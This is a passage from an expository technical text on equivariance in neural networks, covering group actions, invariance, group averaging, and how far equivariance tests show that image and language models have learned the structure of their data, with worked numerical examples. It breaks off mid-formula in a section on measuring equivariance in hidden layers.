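# Equivariance as a test of whether a learned model has captured the structure of its data, and its limits for language models

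## Groups, transformations and equivariant functions

A function is equivariant if, when its input changes in a certain way, its output changes in a matching way. A program that marks the eyes in a photograph is equivariant to rotation if turning the photograph by ninety degrees turns the marks by ninety degrees and does nothing else to them. The idea comes from the mathematics of symmetry. It matters in machine learning because a neural network is also a function, with many values, called weights, that training adjusts to fit examples. Engineers can design a network to be equivariant whatever its weights are. Researchers can also train a network without that design and check whether it has become equivariant, which may tell them whether it learned the structure of its data or only surface patterns. In both cases they have to state exactly which input changes they mean and which output changes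 count as matching.

### Groups and their actions

The changes in question usually form a group, which is a set of transformations with three properties: performing any two in sequence gives a member of the set, one member does nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, introduce the idea with the rotations of a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Rotating by 90 degrees twice is the same as rotating by 180, rotating by 0 does nothing, and rotating by 270 undoes a rotation by 90. The formal definition also requires that (ab)c = a(bc), which holds automatically for transformations performed in sequence. Groups can be infinite, like the rotations by any angle, or finite but huge, like the reorderings of a hundred objects. Many familiar changes don't belong to any group. Cropping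 a photograph has no inverse because nothing restores the missing pixels, and paraphrasing a sentence fails for reasons discussed later.

A group is a set of transformations with a rule for combining them. A group action defines what those transformations do to objects: it takes a transformation g and an object x and returns an object, gx. The do-nothing transformation must leave every object unchanged, and applying h and then g must give the same object as applying the combined transformation gh, so (gh)x = g(hx). The same group can act on many kinds of object. For example, a quarter-turn permutes the corners of a square, moves the pixels of an image and rotates an arrow.

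The orbit of x is the set of all versions of x that the group can produce. When the four rotations act on images, the orbit of the Mona Lisa contains four pictures, one upright and three turned. An object with symmetry of its own has a smaller orbit, and the orbit of a blank square canvas contains only the canvas itself. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy, 2024) notes that distinct orbits never overlap. Each object the group acts on therefore belongs to exactly one orbit.

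### Two routes to one output

Let f be a function from a space of inputs to a space of outputs, and let a group act on both spaces. The function is equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x)

for every transformation g in the group and every input x. The left side is one route from x to a final output: transform the input, then apply f. The right side is another: apply f to the original input, then transform the result. Zhong, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Algebra for Neural Networks*, draw the condition as a diagram of arrows in which both routes end at the same place.

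Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which transforming the input does not change the output, so f(gx) = f(x) and the function has a single value on each orbit. A face-recognition system should be invariant, returning the same name for all four Mona Lisas, but a system that locates the eyes should return different coordinates for each. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, consider equivariance generally more useful than invariance inside a network. A face is a set of features in a particular arrangement, and if the detectors for eyes and mouths give the same response wherever those features lie, later stages cannot check the arrangement.

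The letter g can stand for different operations on the two sides of the equation. Cohen and Welling require only that both operations respect the way the group's members combine. One example in *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) is a network that predicts a molecule's magnetic moment, where a rotation moves all the atoms in the input and turns one arrow in the output. The operations differ more in an image network that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020). It has ten curve detectors, units that each respond to the same curve in a different orientation. Rotating the image about a point passes the activity from one detector to the next, so the output action reorders a list of ten numbers.

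The equation f(gx) = g f(x) does not require a group. Petrache and Trivedi (2024), in *Generalized grammar rules and structure-based generalization beyond classical equivariance for lexical tasks*, remark that a way of combining transformations is enough to state it. We can therefore check it for a transformation that has no inverse. Without inverses, though, there is no guarantee that the inputs divide into separate orbits or that the change to the output can be undone.

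### Four numbers on a ring

The cyclic shifts of a row of four numbers, such as (3, 1, 4, 1), form a group. A shift by one place moves the last number to the front and the others one place to the right, which gives (1, 3, 1, 4). It takes four of these shifts to restore the original row, so the group has four members and the orbit of this row has four rows.

We can apply three functions to each of them. The first function subtracts each number from its right-hand neighbour, treating the first number as the neighbour of the last. The second adds the four numbers. The third computes a position-weighted sum, which is the first number times 1, plus the second times 2, and so on.

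| Row | Neighbour differences | Sum | Position-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 4, 1) | (−2, 3, −3, 2) | 9 | 21 |
| (1, 3, 1, 4) | (2, −2, 3, −3) | 9 | 26 |
| (4, 1, 3, 1) | (−3, 2, −2, 3) | 9 | 19 |
| (1, 4, 1, 3) | (3, −3, 2, −2) | 9 | 24 |

The differences shift exactly as the row shifts, so taking differences is equivariant. The sum stays at 9, so it is invariant. The position-weighted sum changes from 3 + 2 + 12 + 4 = 21 to 1 + 6 + 3 + 16 = 26, and is neither equivariant nor invariant.

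No action on the outputs can make the weighted sum equivariant to shifts. For the earlier row, a shift would have to send 21 to 26. But the row (0, 0, 7, 0) also has a weighted sum of 21, and a shift turns it into (0, 0, 0, 7), whose weighted sum is 28. The action would have to send 21 to both 26 and 28. Cohen and Welling give the general principle that if an equivariant function has the same output for two inputs, it must still have the same output for both after any transformation in the group is applied to them.

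In other cases, changing the output action makes the test too easy to pass. Suppose a function multiplies each number by its position without adding up the results. It turns (3, 1, 4, 1) into (3, 2, 12, 4), and the shifted row (1, 3, 1, 4) into (1, 6, 3, 16), which is not a shift of (3, 2, 12, 4). The function is therefore not equivariant if the output action is a shift. But if the output action divides each number by its position, shifts the results and multiplies them by their new positions, the function passes for every row.

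Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, point out that any invertible function has a matching output rule, because one can undo the function, transform the input and apply the function again. They therefore ask for a simple rule, such as a linear one, that works for every image. Here the rule of dividing, shifting and multiplying is linear, so that requirement would not exclude it. It is safer to fix the output action beforehand, based on what the outputs mean, because a claim of equivariance that leaves the output action open may have very little content.

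### When the output is a probability

Many models return probabilities in place of a single answer, and the definition then applies to the whole distribution. Chiu and colleagues call a conditional distribution P equivariant if

P(B | x) = P(gB | gx)

for every input x, every transformation g and every set B of possible outputs, where gB is the set B after the transformation. In words, the distribution for the transformed input must be the transformed version of the distribution for the original input.

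Suppose a model is given the same four numbers and picks one of the four positions, with probability proportional to the number there. For (3, 1, 4, 1) the probabilities are 3/9, 1/9, 4/9 and 1/9. For the shifted row (1, 3, 1, 4) they are 1/9, 3/9, 1/9 and 4/9. The probabilities shift with the numbers, so the model is equivariant. Even so, it may pick the third position in the original row and the second in the shifted row, where the matching pick would be the fourth. A mismatch between two sampled answers therefore does not prove that the underlying distributions fail to match.

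Every shift leaves the row (5, 5, 5, 5) unchanged, so a deterministic equivariant function cannot pick a position in it. Doing so would require f(x) = f(gx) = g f(x), and no position stays in place under every shift. The probabilistic model assigns 1/4 to each position and remains equivariant. Apart from such cases, the two definitions are closely related. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (Bloem-Reddy and Teh, 2019) proves that an equivariant distribution amounts to an equivariant function with an extra input of pure noise, under technical conditions that include the symmetry of the input distribution itself.

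Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models*, state the same condition in a form that suits experiments on models that fill in missing text. A model is equivariant on x if running it on gx and then undoing g on its answers gives the same distribution of results for every g. They also warn that an equivariant model may be consistently wrong, which is true under every version of the definition. For example, if a program computing the neighbour differences above subtracts in the wrong order, every sign is reversed, but the wrong answers still shift with the row just as the right ones would.

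### Exact or approximate, built in or learned

Trained networks seldom satisfy the equation exactly, and even simple operations violate it at the edges. Suppose the row of four does not wrap round, so that a shift drops the last number and puts a zero at the front. Then (3, 1, 4, 1) becomes (0, 3, 1, 4). The differences change from (−2, 3, −3) to (3, −2, 3), which matches a shift except at the left end, where the value depends on the added zero. The same thing happens at the borders of images.

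Lenc and Vedaldi discuss the histogram of oriented gradients, a hand-designed description of an image that counts edges by direction. Mirroring the image permutes the counts exactly, and so does a half-turn. A quarter-turn does so only approximately, because most implementations divide 180 degrees of direction into nine 20-degree bins, and a 90-degree rotation moves an edge by four and a half bins. Approximate equivariance means that f(gx) and g f(x) are close, and formulas for how close appear with the methods of measurement.

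Equivariance is built in when the network's design guarantees it, and convolution is the standard case. A general linear layer that maps four numbers to four numbers has a table of sixteen weights. Column j of the table is the layer's output for an input with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Shifting this input by one place moves the 1 to the next position, so if the layer is equivariant, the next column must be column j shifted by one place. The first column therefore determines all the others, which leaves four free weights instead of sixteen.

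Bamieh (2018), in *Discovering Transforms*, covers such tables, called circulant matrices, and their link with circular convolution, which applies the same weights at every position. The neighbour differences are an example, with weights −1 and +1. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) proves that a linear layer is shift-equivariant if and only if it is a convolution. Practical image networks use small filters that cover only a few neighbouring pixels, a further assumption that the symmetry does not require. Applying the same nonlinear function at every position preserves equivariance, as does stacking layers, so a deep network built this way is also shift-equivariant, apart from effects at the edges and where layers skip positions.

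The guarantee covers only shifts. Cohen and Welling show that rotating an image and then applying a filter generally gives a different result from applying the filter and then rotating the output. They also observe that if an ordinary convolutional network learns rotated copies of one filter, the outputs of those copies, taken together, are equivariant to rotation. The ten curve detectors that Olah and colleagues describe are copies of this kind. Such learned equivariance depends on the weights that training produced, and it may be approximate or have gaps.

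Engineers can encourage equivariance through data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the examples. Zhong and colleagues cite a controlled comparison between ordinary networks and the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has geometric symmetries built in. With augmentation and enough passes over the data, the ordinary networks matched its data efficiency, but it still performed better at every level of compute in the study. A network without built-in symmetry can therefore get a good part of the benefit, but we have to measure whether a particular network has done so.

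### What a language model computes

A language model divides text into tokens, which are often parts of words and come from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. An embedding table turns each token in the sequence into a list of numbers, many layers of computation transform these lists, and a final step produces a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are then converted into probabilities. To write a text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

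The definition for distributions also applies to a language model's next-token probabilities. Suppose a model is given "Anna lent Ben a bicycle. The owner of the bicycle is" and assigns 0.90 to "Anna" and 0.04 to "Ben", where each name is one token. Swapping the two names throughout the text twice restores the original, so the swap and the identity transformation, which changes nothing, form a group of two members. If the model is equivariant under this group, then for "Ben lent Anna a bicycle. The owner of the bicycle is" it assigns 0.90 to "Ben" and 0.04 to "Anna", and the probabilities of all other tokens stay the same.

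*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) and *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) both show that relabelling the vocabulary leaves a model's predictions the same up to the relabelling, if one rearranges the embedding table and the output weights to match. This result compares two models with different weights, so it does not show whether a single trained model is equivariant. A test of a trained model keeps the weights fixed and changes only the text, and after training the weights for "Anna" and "Ben" generally differ.

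A model can be designed to be equivariant to the renaming of symbols. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) describes a model that runs a parallel stream of computation for each interchangeable symbol and combines the streams with operations that ignore their order. Renaming those symbols in the input therefore provably renames them in the output. An ordinary language model has no such guarantee for the names it reads, so if its probabilities change to match a renaming, that is a result of training.

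## The argument from equivariance to learned structure

The argument that an equivariance test can reveal learned structure has four steps:

1. The data have a symmetry.
2. The best possible predictor for those data therefore has the same symmetry.
3. A model that lacks the symmetry has missed some of the structure.
4. A model that has the symmetry has captured that structure.

A short proof shows that if the data are symmetric, the best predictor is too. The other claims are not true in general, and each supports a conclusion about a particular model only under certain conditions.

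### The best predictor for symmetric data

Let p(x, y) be the probability that an input x occurs together with an answer y. The data are symmetric if p(gx, gy) = p(x, y) for every transformation g in the group, which means that a transformed input with its transformed answer is exactly as common as the original pair. To get the probability of an input alone, we add up over all possible answers. Because g has an inverse, gy runs through all the answers when y does, so

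p(gx) = Σ p(gx, gy) = Σ p(x, y) = p(x),

where the sums run over y. The probability of an answer given an input is the probability of the pair divided by the probability of the input. Therefore

p(gy | gx) = p(gx, gy) / p(gx) = p(x, y) / p(x) = p(y | x).

This is the equivariance condition for probabilities. Bloem-Reddy and Teh state a general version that also covers continuous quantities and holds in both directions. When the input distribution satisfies p(gx) = p(x), the conditional distribution is equivariant if and only if the joint distribution is symmetric.

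The best predictor depends on p(y | x) and on how the task penalizes errors. A common penalty for a probabilistic model is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the answer that occurred, and no model has a lower expected penalty than p(y | x) itself. If the task asks for numbers and the penalty is the squared error, the best prediction is the mean of y given x, which is also equivariant as long as g acts linearly on the outputs. If the task asks for the single most probable answer, the best predictor can be equivariant except where there are ties, as with the row (5, 5, 5, 5) earlier.

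### Prediction needs less symmetry than density modelling

The derivation used p(gx) = p(x), but the predictor can be symmetric even when this equality doesn't hold. Suppose a camera at a junction records which lane each cyclist uses and which way the cyclist turns. In either lane, 70% of cyclists turn towards the side their lane is on. A mirror reflection swaps both the lanes and the turns.

| Lane and turn | Probability if both lanes are equally busy | Probability if the left lane is four times as busy |
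|---|---|---|
| Left lane, turns left | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Left lane, turns right | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Right lane, turns right | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Right lane, turns left | 0.15 | 0.06 |

When the lanes are equally busy, reflecting a case never changes its probability. When the left lane is busier, it does. For example, turning left from the left lane has probability 0.56, while its reflection, turning right from the right lane, has probability 0.14. But the probability of turning towards one's own side is 0.7 in both lanes (0.56/0.8 and 0.14/0.2), so the best predictor of the turn is equivariant in both situations.

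A density model, by contrast, assigns a probability to the input itself, which here should be 0.8 for the left lane and 0.2 for the right. A density model that respects the reflection has to assign 0.5 to each, which raises its average loss by about 0.28 bits per cyclist. A density model can therefore respect the reflection without added loss only if p(gx) = p(x), whereas a predictor needs only p(gy | gx) = p(y | x).

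Statisticians can test for these two properties separately. In *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry*, Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023) test whether p(x) is symmetric by comparing a sample with randomly transformed copies of it. They use another method for the conditional distribution, because in many problems the inputs are known to be uneven. For some infinite groups, such as the shifts along an endless line, no probability distribution over inputs can be symmetric, although the conditional distribution may be. Their method moves every input to a standard member of its orbit and applies the same transformation to its answer. The conditional distribution is equivariant exactly when, within an orbit, the standardised answer does not depend on where the input started. In the example, we would reflect the right-lane cyclists into the left lane and check that 70% of them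 now turn left, as the original left-lane cyclists do.

A language model does both jobs, because the product of its next-token probabilities is a probability for the whole text. This is why uneven word frequencies matter so much in later sections. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) discusses a language model that Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained to generate crystals written as text, with the atoms in a list. The order of the list has no physical meaning, yet training on shuffled lists made the generated crystals worse. Lawrence and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the original lists from shuffled ones, and it was right 95% of the time. The dataset evidently followed ordering conventions, and a generator that ignores them is a poorer model of that dataset.

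### When the data lack the symmetry

The same kind of classifier can check any dataset. Lawrence and colleagues randomly transform half of the examples and train a small network to recognise which ones they transformed. If the inputs are symmetric, the network's accuracy cannot exceed 50%. For MNIST's handwritten digits under quarter-turns, the ceiling is 87.5%, because a quarter of the transformed images are rotated by zero degrees, and the classifier came close to it. For QM9, a collection of about 133,000 small molecules, it reached 98.3% under rotations in space, even though a molecule's energy does not depend on its orientation. The software that generated the molecular shapes probably aligned them. When they cut the molecules into small neighbourhoods of atoms, accuracy fell to 65.9%, so the neighbourhoods were much closer to symmetric than the whole molecules.

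A predictor can be symmetric even when its inputs are uneven, as the cyclist example shows. A more serious problem arises if the correct answer does not transform as expected. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced three terms for how a model's symmetry can relate to its task, and *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defined them for single inputs. Let f*(x) be the true answer for an input x that occurs in the data, and let g be a transformation to which the model is equivariant.

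- The equivariance is correct at x if gx also occurs and f*(gx) = g f*(x).
- It is incorrect if gx occurs but f*(gx) differs from g f*(x).
- It is extrinsic if gx never occurs.

*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) uses the same definitions of correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance. Suppose a digit classifier is invariant to half-turns, so it always gives an image and its upside-down version the same label. This invariance is correct for 0, which still looks like 0 after a half-turn, and incorrect for 6, which becomes 9. It is extrinsic for 4, because an upside-down 4 is not a digit that people write.

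Incorrect equivariance limits accuracy, and we can calculate the limit in advance. An invariant classifier gives every input in an orbit the same label, so the best it can do is choose the most common true label and get the rest wrong. If all ten digits are equally frequent and a turned 6 is identical to a 9, the classifier must get half of the sixes and nines wrong, which is 10% of all digits. The 2023 paper tested this on printed digits with a network invariant to quarter-turns and reflections. The network correctly classified 63.1% of the sixes and 76.2% of the nines, compared with 94.9% and 96.1% for an ordinary convolutional network.

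These scores are above the calculated 50%, and Wang and colleagues suggest that in some fonts a turned 9 differs slightly from a 6. On handwritten digits the invariant network scored much higher, with 93.7% on sixes and 95.3% on nines. This supports another reading of the example, in which Lawrence and colleagues treat 6 and 9 as distinct shapes that look similar, so a turned 6 is an unusual input and not a 9. Whether the symmetry is incorrect or extrinsic then depends on how finely we distinguish the inputs.

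Changing the output action can also repair the symmetry. If a half-turn swaps the labels 6 and 9 and leaves 0 and 8 unchanged, the true labels for these four digits transform correctly, and a good classifier should be equivariant under this action. The data have a symmetry, but it differs from the one built into the invariant network.

With extrinsic equivariance, the data do not determine the correct answer for gx, and imposing the symmetry may help or hurt. In the 2022 paper, networks estimated how far three toy ducks had turned between two pictures. When the camera viewed the scene at an angle, a rotated picture no longer looked like any picture in the dataset. A rotation-equivariant network still did better than an ordinary one, especially with few examples. In the 2023 paper, a simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right of a workspace whose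 two sides differed only in their shades of grey. A network equivariant to left–right flips succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. Because the observed data cannot justify a symmetry of this kind, assuming one requires some other justification.

### Accurate models that lack the symmetry

If the true answers do have the symmetry, must an asymmetric model have missed something? In one setting the answer is yes, and we can say by how much. It involves group averaging, which turns any model f into an equivariant one:

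Qf(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ f(gx).

To compute Qf, we run the model f on the input transformed by each of the group's |G| members, undo the transformation on each output, and average the results. This averaging leaves an equivariant model unchanged, so the difference between f and Qf is the asymmetric part of f.

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove that the asymmetric part is pure error. They assume that p(gx) = p(x), that the true function is equivariant, and that any noise in the answers is independent of the inputs and averages to zero. The group must also act on outputs without changing distances. Then

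error of f − error of Qf = average of ‖f(x) − Qf(x)‖²,

where the errors are mean squared errors. Suppose x and gx are equally common, the true answer for both is 10, and the model outputs 13 for x and 9 for gx. Its squared errors are 9 and 1, with a mean of 5. The averaged model outputs 11 for both and has an error of 1. The difference is 4, which is also the squared distance of 13 and 9 from 11.

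The result depends on the inputs being symmetric. Suppose instead that x makes up 90% of the data and gx 10%, and the model outputs the correct 10 for x but 16 for gx. Its mean squared error is 0.1 × 36 = 3.6. Averaging gives 13 for both inputs and raises the error to 9. Lawrence and colleagues show that in linear regression with uneven inputs, averaging a fitted model can increase its error without limit. If gx never occurs, the asymmetry does not add to the model's error.

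Real networks are often in this last situation. A convolutional network that Lawrence and colleagues trained on upright digits correctly classified 98.8% of upright test digits, but only 40.7% of test digits given random quarter-turns. About a quarter of those digits were still upright, so accuracy on the rest must have been near 21%. The network was far from rotation-invariant, yet it had learned nearly everything it needed to classify the digits in its dataset.

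Whether the model missed structure depends on which inputs matter, and so on its intended use as much as on the model itself. For sorting scanned envelopes it hardly did, since the digits arrive upright, but for reading labels on objects lying at any angle it clearly did. The missing structure can go unnoticed until the inputs change. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) cites findings by Gruver and colleagues (2023) and Moskalev and colleagues (2023) that errors from unlearned equivariance may appear further from the training data. Experiments that withhold certain poses during training, covered in a later section, test this directly.

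An asymmetric model may also have learned more structure than a symmetric one. ModelNet40 contains three-dimensional models of objects in 40 categories, and researchers commonly use a version in which the objects share an alignment. Training on randomly rotated copies reduced accuracy on the original test objects from 78.1% to 62.0%. Lawrence and colleagues also tried to predict the category from an object's orientation alone, and were right 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotations had removed the information. So orientation carries a little information about the category in this dataset, and a rotation-invariant model cannot use it.

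Lack of data also causes asymmetry. Elesedy and Zaidi calculate its effect for ordinary linear regression with d normally distributed inputs whose order does not matter. With n > d + 1 examples, the asymmetric part of the fitted model adds an expected error of σ²(d − 1)/(n − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise. With ten inputs, this is 0.45σ² for 31 examples and 0.009σ² for 1,011. The same method on the same task looks quite asymmetric with 31 examples and almost symmetric with 1,011, because it fits more of the noise when it has fewer examples.

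A weaker claim still holds. If the true answers transform correctly and the model's answers on x and gx do not match, then at least one of the model's answers is wrong. We can conclude this without knowing the correct answer, but the mismatch does not show that the mistake matters or that the model has failed to learn the pattern in its training data.

### Symmetric models that have learned nothing

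The claim that a symmetric model has captured the structure is much easier to refute. A constant function is invariant to every transformation of its input, so a digit classifier that labels every image "3" passes every test of invariance. The same problem arises with equivariance. A program that is supposed to mark the eyes in a photograph but never marks anything is perfectly equivariant, because rotating an empty set of marks leaves it empty.

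An untrained network with built-in symmetry is another counterexample. A convolutional network is equivariant to shifts even when its weights are random. Lawrence and colleagues used a randomly initialised equivariant network to read off the orientations in the ModelNet40 experiment, because the output of such a network turns with any object it is given.

Group averaging provides the third counterexample, since it makes any function equivariant. Applying Qf to a transformed input hx gives the average of g⁻¹ f(ghx) over all g. As g runs through the group, so does k = gh, and g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹. If h acts linearly on the outputs, we can take it outside the average, which leaves h times the average of k⁻¹ f(kx), or h Qf(x).

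For example, averaging the four position-weighted sums in the previous section's table gives 22.5 for every row, so the averaged function is invariant. It is just 2.5 times the plain sum of the row. Averaging made the function invariant by discarding the information about position, without learning anything about rows of numbers.

In *Equi-Tuning*, Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues apply this formula to pretrained networks, including image classifiers and the language model GPT-2. They show that it makes a network equivariant while changing its outputs as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes over an orbit. The method requires running the model once for each member of the group. In *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks*, Baltaji, Basu and Varshney (2023) reduce the number of runs for some groups that are products of smaller ones, so that it grows with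 the sum of the smaller groups' sizes instead of their product. Their construction is less expressive than the full average.

Averaging makes a model symmetric and often improves it, but neither effect shows that the original model had learned the symmetry. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) proves for a mirror symmetry that averaging cannot raise the expected error if the true function is equivariant, the inputs are symmetric, and the loss is convex and unaffected by reflecting prediction and answer together. For a convex loss, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. The other conditions ensure that the model does equally well on average on the original and reflected inputs. The proof does not assume that the original model has learned the symmetry.

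### Averaging the answers of a language model

In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) apply group averaging to language models without changing the models' weights. A graph, for example, is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. Renumbering the nodes or listing the edges in another order does not change the graph. Tahmasebi and Weber give a model several such rewritings of the same question and take a vote among its answers.

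A graph with 20 nodes has about 2 × 10¹⁸ renumberings, too many to average over in full. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that a random sample of rewritings gives a good approximation, and that the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the group's size. They also prove that sampling repeatedly from the original prompt cannot replace sampling rewritings, because two models can behave identically on that prompt but differ on the rewritings.

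A vote over rewritings of the input can make a system nearly invariant even when the model inside it is not. Qwen2.5-7B had to count the edges of graphs with 24 nodes. Its chance of a correct answer on a random rewriting was 38%, and it was right on all 16 rewritings for only 6% of the graphs. The vote over the same 16 rewritings was right for 92%. Most of the system's invariance came from the vote. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small transformer from scratch to count edges, using one fixed way of writing graphs. It was perfect on that format, 85% accurate on a random rewriting and 99.5% accurate with a vote. A second copy, trained on random rewritings, was invariant by itself and gained nothing from voting. A test of the outputs alone could hardly distinguish the first copy with a vote from the second copy without one.

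The averages have to use the correct output action. Tahmasebi and Weber reordered the four options in multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. The model's accuracy was 91.8% in the original order and 94.6% with a vote over 16 orders, after each chosen letter was translated back to the option it stood for. Without this translation, the vote was right 24.4% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing, because the same letter referred to different options across orders.

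Averaging cannot correct a mistake that the model makes in every version. The clearest case in these experiments was the question of whether a graph contains a cycle, a path that returns to its starting node. On graphs with eight nodes and no cycle, every model tended to answer "yes" however the graph was written. A single answer was "yes" in 48% of cases for these graphs, and across the rewritings the figure was 62%. When the wrong answer is more likely than the right one, a vote makes it more likely still, so voting made the answers more consistent but less accurate than a single answer.

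### What one correct answer adds

These counterexamples show that equivariance is not sufficient for having learned the task. Combined with accuracy, however, it is very informative. Suppose the true function f* is equivariant, the model f is equivariant, and the model is right on a single input x. Then

f(gx) = g f(x) = g f*(x) = f*(gx)

for every g, so the model is right on the whole orbit of x. An equivariant model that gives one correct answer about a 20-node graph is correct for all 2 × 10¹⁸ ways of numbering it. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) proves a statistical version. The losses of an equivariant model on a full sample have the same distribution as its losses on one representative of each orbit, so nothing is lost by testing the representatives alone.

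Conversely, a model that is right on an entire orbit must be equivariant there, because the true answers are equivariant. So a model is right on an entire orbit exactly when it is equivariant on that orbit and right on at least one input in it. Hong and colleagues measure how often a model solves a problem in at least one presentation and how often it solves the problem in all of them. The two rates would be equal for an exactly equivariant model that gives one fixed answer per input.

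The argument also applies when a model passes the equivariance test for only some transformations. If the model is right on x, its answer on gx is right exactly when it equals g f(x). The share of transformations that pass is then the model's accuracy across the orbit, and we can measure it with only one labelled example. If the model is wrong on x, every pass is another wrong answer. Equivariance is therefore worth reporting separately for the inputs the model gets right, since a single figure for all inputs also counts passes where both answers are wrong.

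Equivariance extends a correct answer on one input to every input in the same orbit, which contains all the inputs that the group's transformations can produce from the first. It doesn't extend the answer to other orbits, so a model may handle every numbering of one graph and fail on another graph with one more edge. With a larger group, a correct answer can extend to more inputs.

### Why answers that change make a stronger test

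A model can pass an invariance test by ignoring whatever the test changes, or even the whole input. It cannot pass this way when the correct answer has to change. For example, a model that always picks option B in multiple-choice questions is perfectly consistent when we reword the question and leave the options in place. If we instead reorder the four options and map its letters back, its choice agrees with the original one only in the 6 of 24 possible orders that keep the same option in position B.

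A model that guesses at random is also unlikely to pass. It has a one in four chance of matching its original choice after one reordering, and about a one in a thousand chance of matching it after each of five reorderings. A model that always gives the same answer, however, is certain to pass a test that only rewords the question. Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model has learned something if a model that has learned nothing would be unlikely to pass.

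Equivariance can also require the output to reveal more about the input than invariance does. An invariant function gives the same output for every input in an orbit. If every transformation other than the identity changes the output, an equivariant function must give as many different outputs on the orbit as the group has members, so the output shows which version of the input it came from. Schlesinger and colleagues use a related fact to test hidden layers. When the output action is invertible, the outputs for x and gx must determine each other. They point out that this is necessary for equivariance but not sufficient, since two outputs can determine each other through a rule that does not match the group.

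Even a test in which the correct answer changes does not exclude every shallow rule. In the earlier example, where Anna lends Ben a bicycle and the model has to name the owner, a model could simply repeat the first name. Swapping the names changes its answer from "Anna" to "Ben", and both answers are right, because the rule "repeat the first name" is equivariant to swapping names. But with "Anna borrowed a bicycle from Ben", the same rule gives the wrong answer both before and after the swap. Swapping names shows that the model's answer follows the names in the text. To find out whether it also depends on who lent and who borrowed, we have to compare sentences that differ by more than a swap of names.

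## Measuring equivariance in a trained network

If we know how a transformation g should act on a network's output, we can measure the distance between the two sides of f(gx) = g f(x) for each input x and transformation g. We usually know this for the final output, because it represents something specific, such as a position or a force. Features in the hidden layers are learned, and nobody specified how they should transform. The available measures differ mainly in what they assume about how g acts on the output.

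### Comparing the two outputs directly

The equivariance error is the average size of the mismatch:

equivariance error = average of ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖².

The average is over the data and the transformations, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The error depends on the scale of the outputs. If we multiply all of them by ten, the error grows a hundredfold, although the model is just as equivariant. *EQ-VAE* (2025), which describes a way to make image encoders more equivariant to scaling and rotation, divides each squared mismatch by ‖f(gx)‖² before averaging. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) converts the mean squared mismatch between images to decibels, using the formula 10 log₁₀(4/mismatch) for pixel values with a range of 2. A mismatch of 0.04 is 20 decibels, and 0.0004 is 40.

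Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, undo the transformation on each output and measure how widely the results spread. If the output action preserves lengths, the spread A satisfies

A² = average of ‖f(gx)‖² − ‖average of g⁻¹ f(gx)‖²,

where both averages run over the group. The second average is Qf(x), the group-averaged model from the previous section, so A is the standard deviation of the outputs around Qf(x). For example, the position-weighted sums of the four shifted rows in the first section were 21, 26, 19 and 24. Their mean square is 513.5 and the square of their mean is 506.25, so A² = 7.25 and A is about 2.7. An invariant function would have a spread of zero.

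An equivariance error means little until we compare it with the model's total error. Domina and colleagues tested a transformer that predicts the energy, forces and stress of a collection of atoms and learned about rotations only from augmented data. The median ratio of equivariance error to total error was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. These ratios overstate how much enforcing symmetry would reduce the total error, because the squared errors add up, as in Elesedy and Zaidi's formula. For example, a model with a root-mean-square error of 1 over an orbit and an equivariance error of 0.31 would still have an error of 0.95 after exact averaging.

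The error can also be low because the model's predictions are close to zero, and zero is the same in every orientation. Early in the same training run, the equivariance error for one component of the stress was small for this reason, and it rose when the model started to predict larger values. Dividing the error by the size of the output helps, but not if the outputs are large and nearly constant.

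The measured error also depends on which transformations are tested. A network built for quarter-turns has no error at 90 degrees but may have a large error at 45. For rotations in space, Domina and colleagues use a fixed grid of orientations that gives the exact average. Some groups, such as shifts along an infinite line, have no uniform average, so researchers must choose a range of transformations, and the result depends on that range.

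If the outputs are probabilities, we can replace the squared distance with a measure of how much two distributions differ, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) describes a measure of this kind that compares each of a classifier's predictions with the average prediction over the orbit.

### Fitting a rule for hidden features

For a hidden layer, we can try to learn the output action from examples. Lenc and Vedaldi collect the features f(x) and f(gx) for many images and look for a matrix A and an offset b such that f(gx) ≈ A f(x) + b. They minimise

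λR(A) + (1/n) Σ loss(f(gxᵢ), A f(xᵢ) + b),

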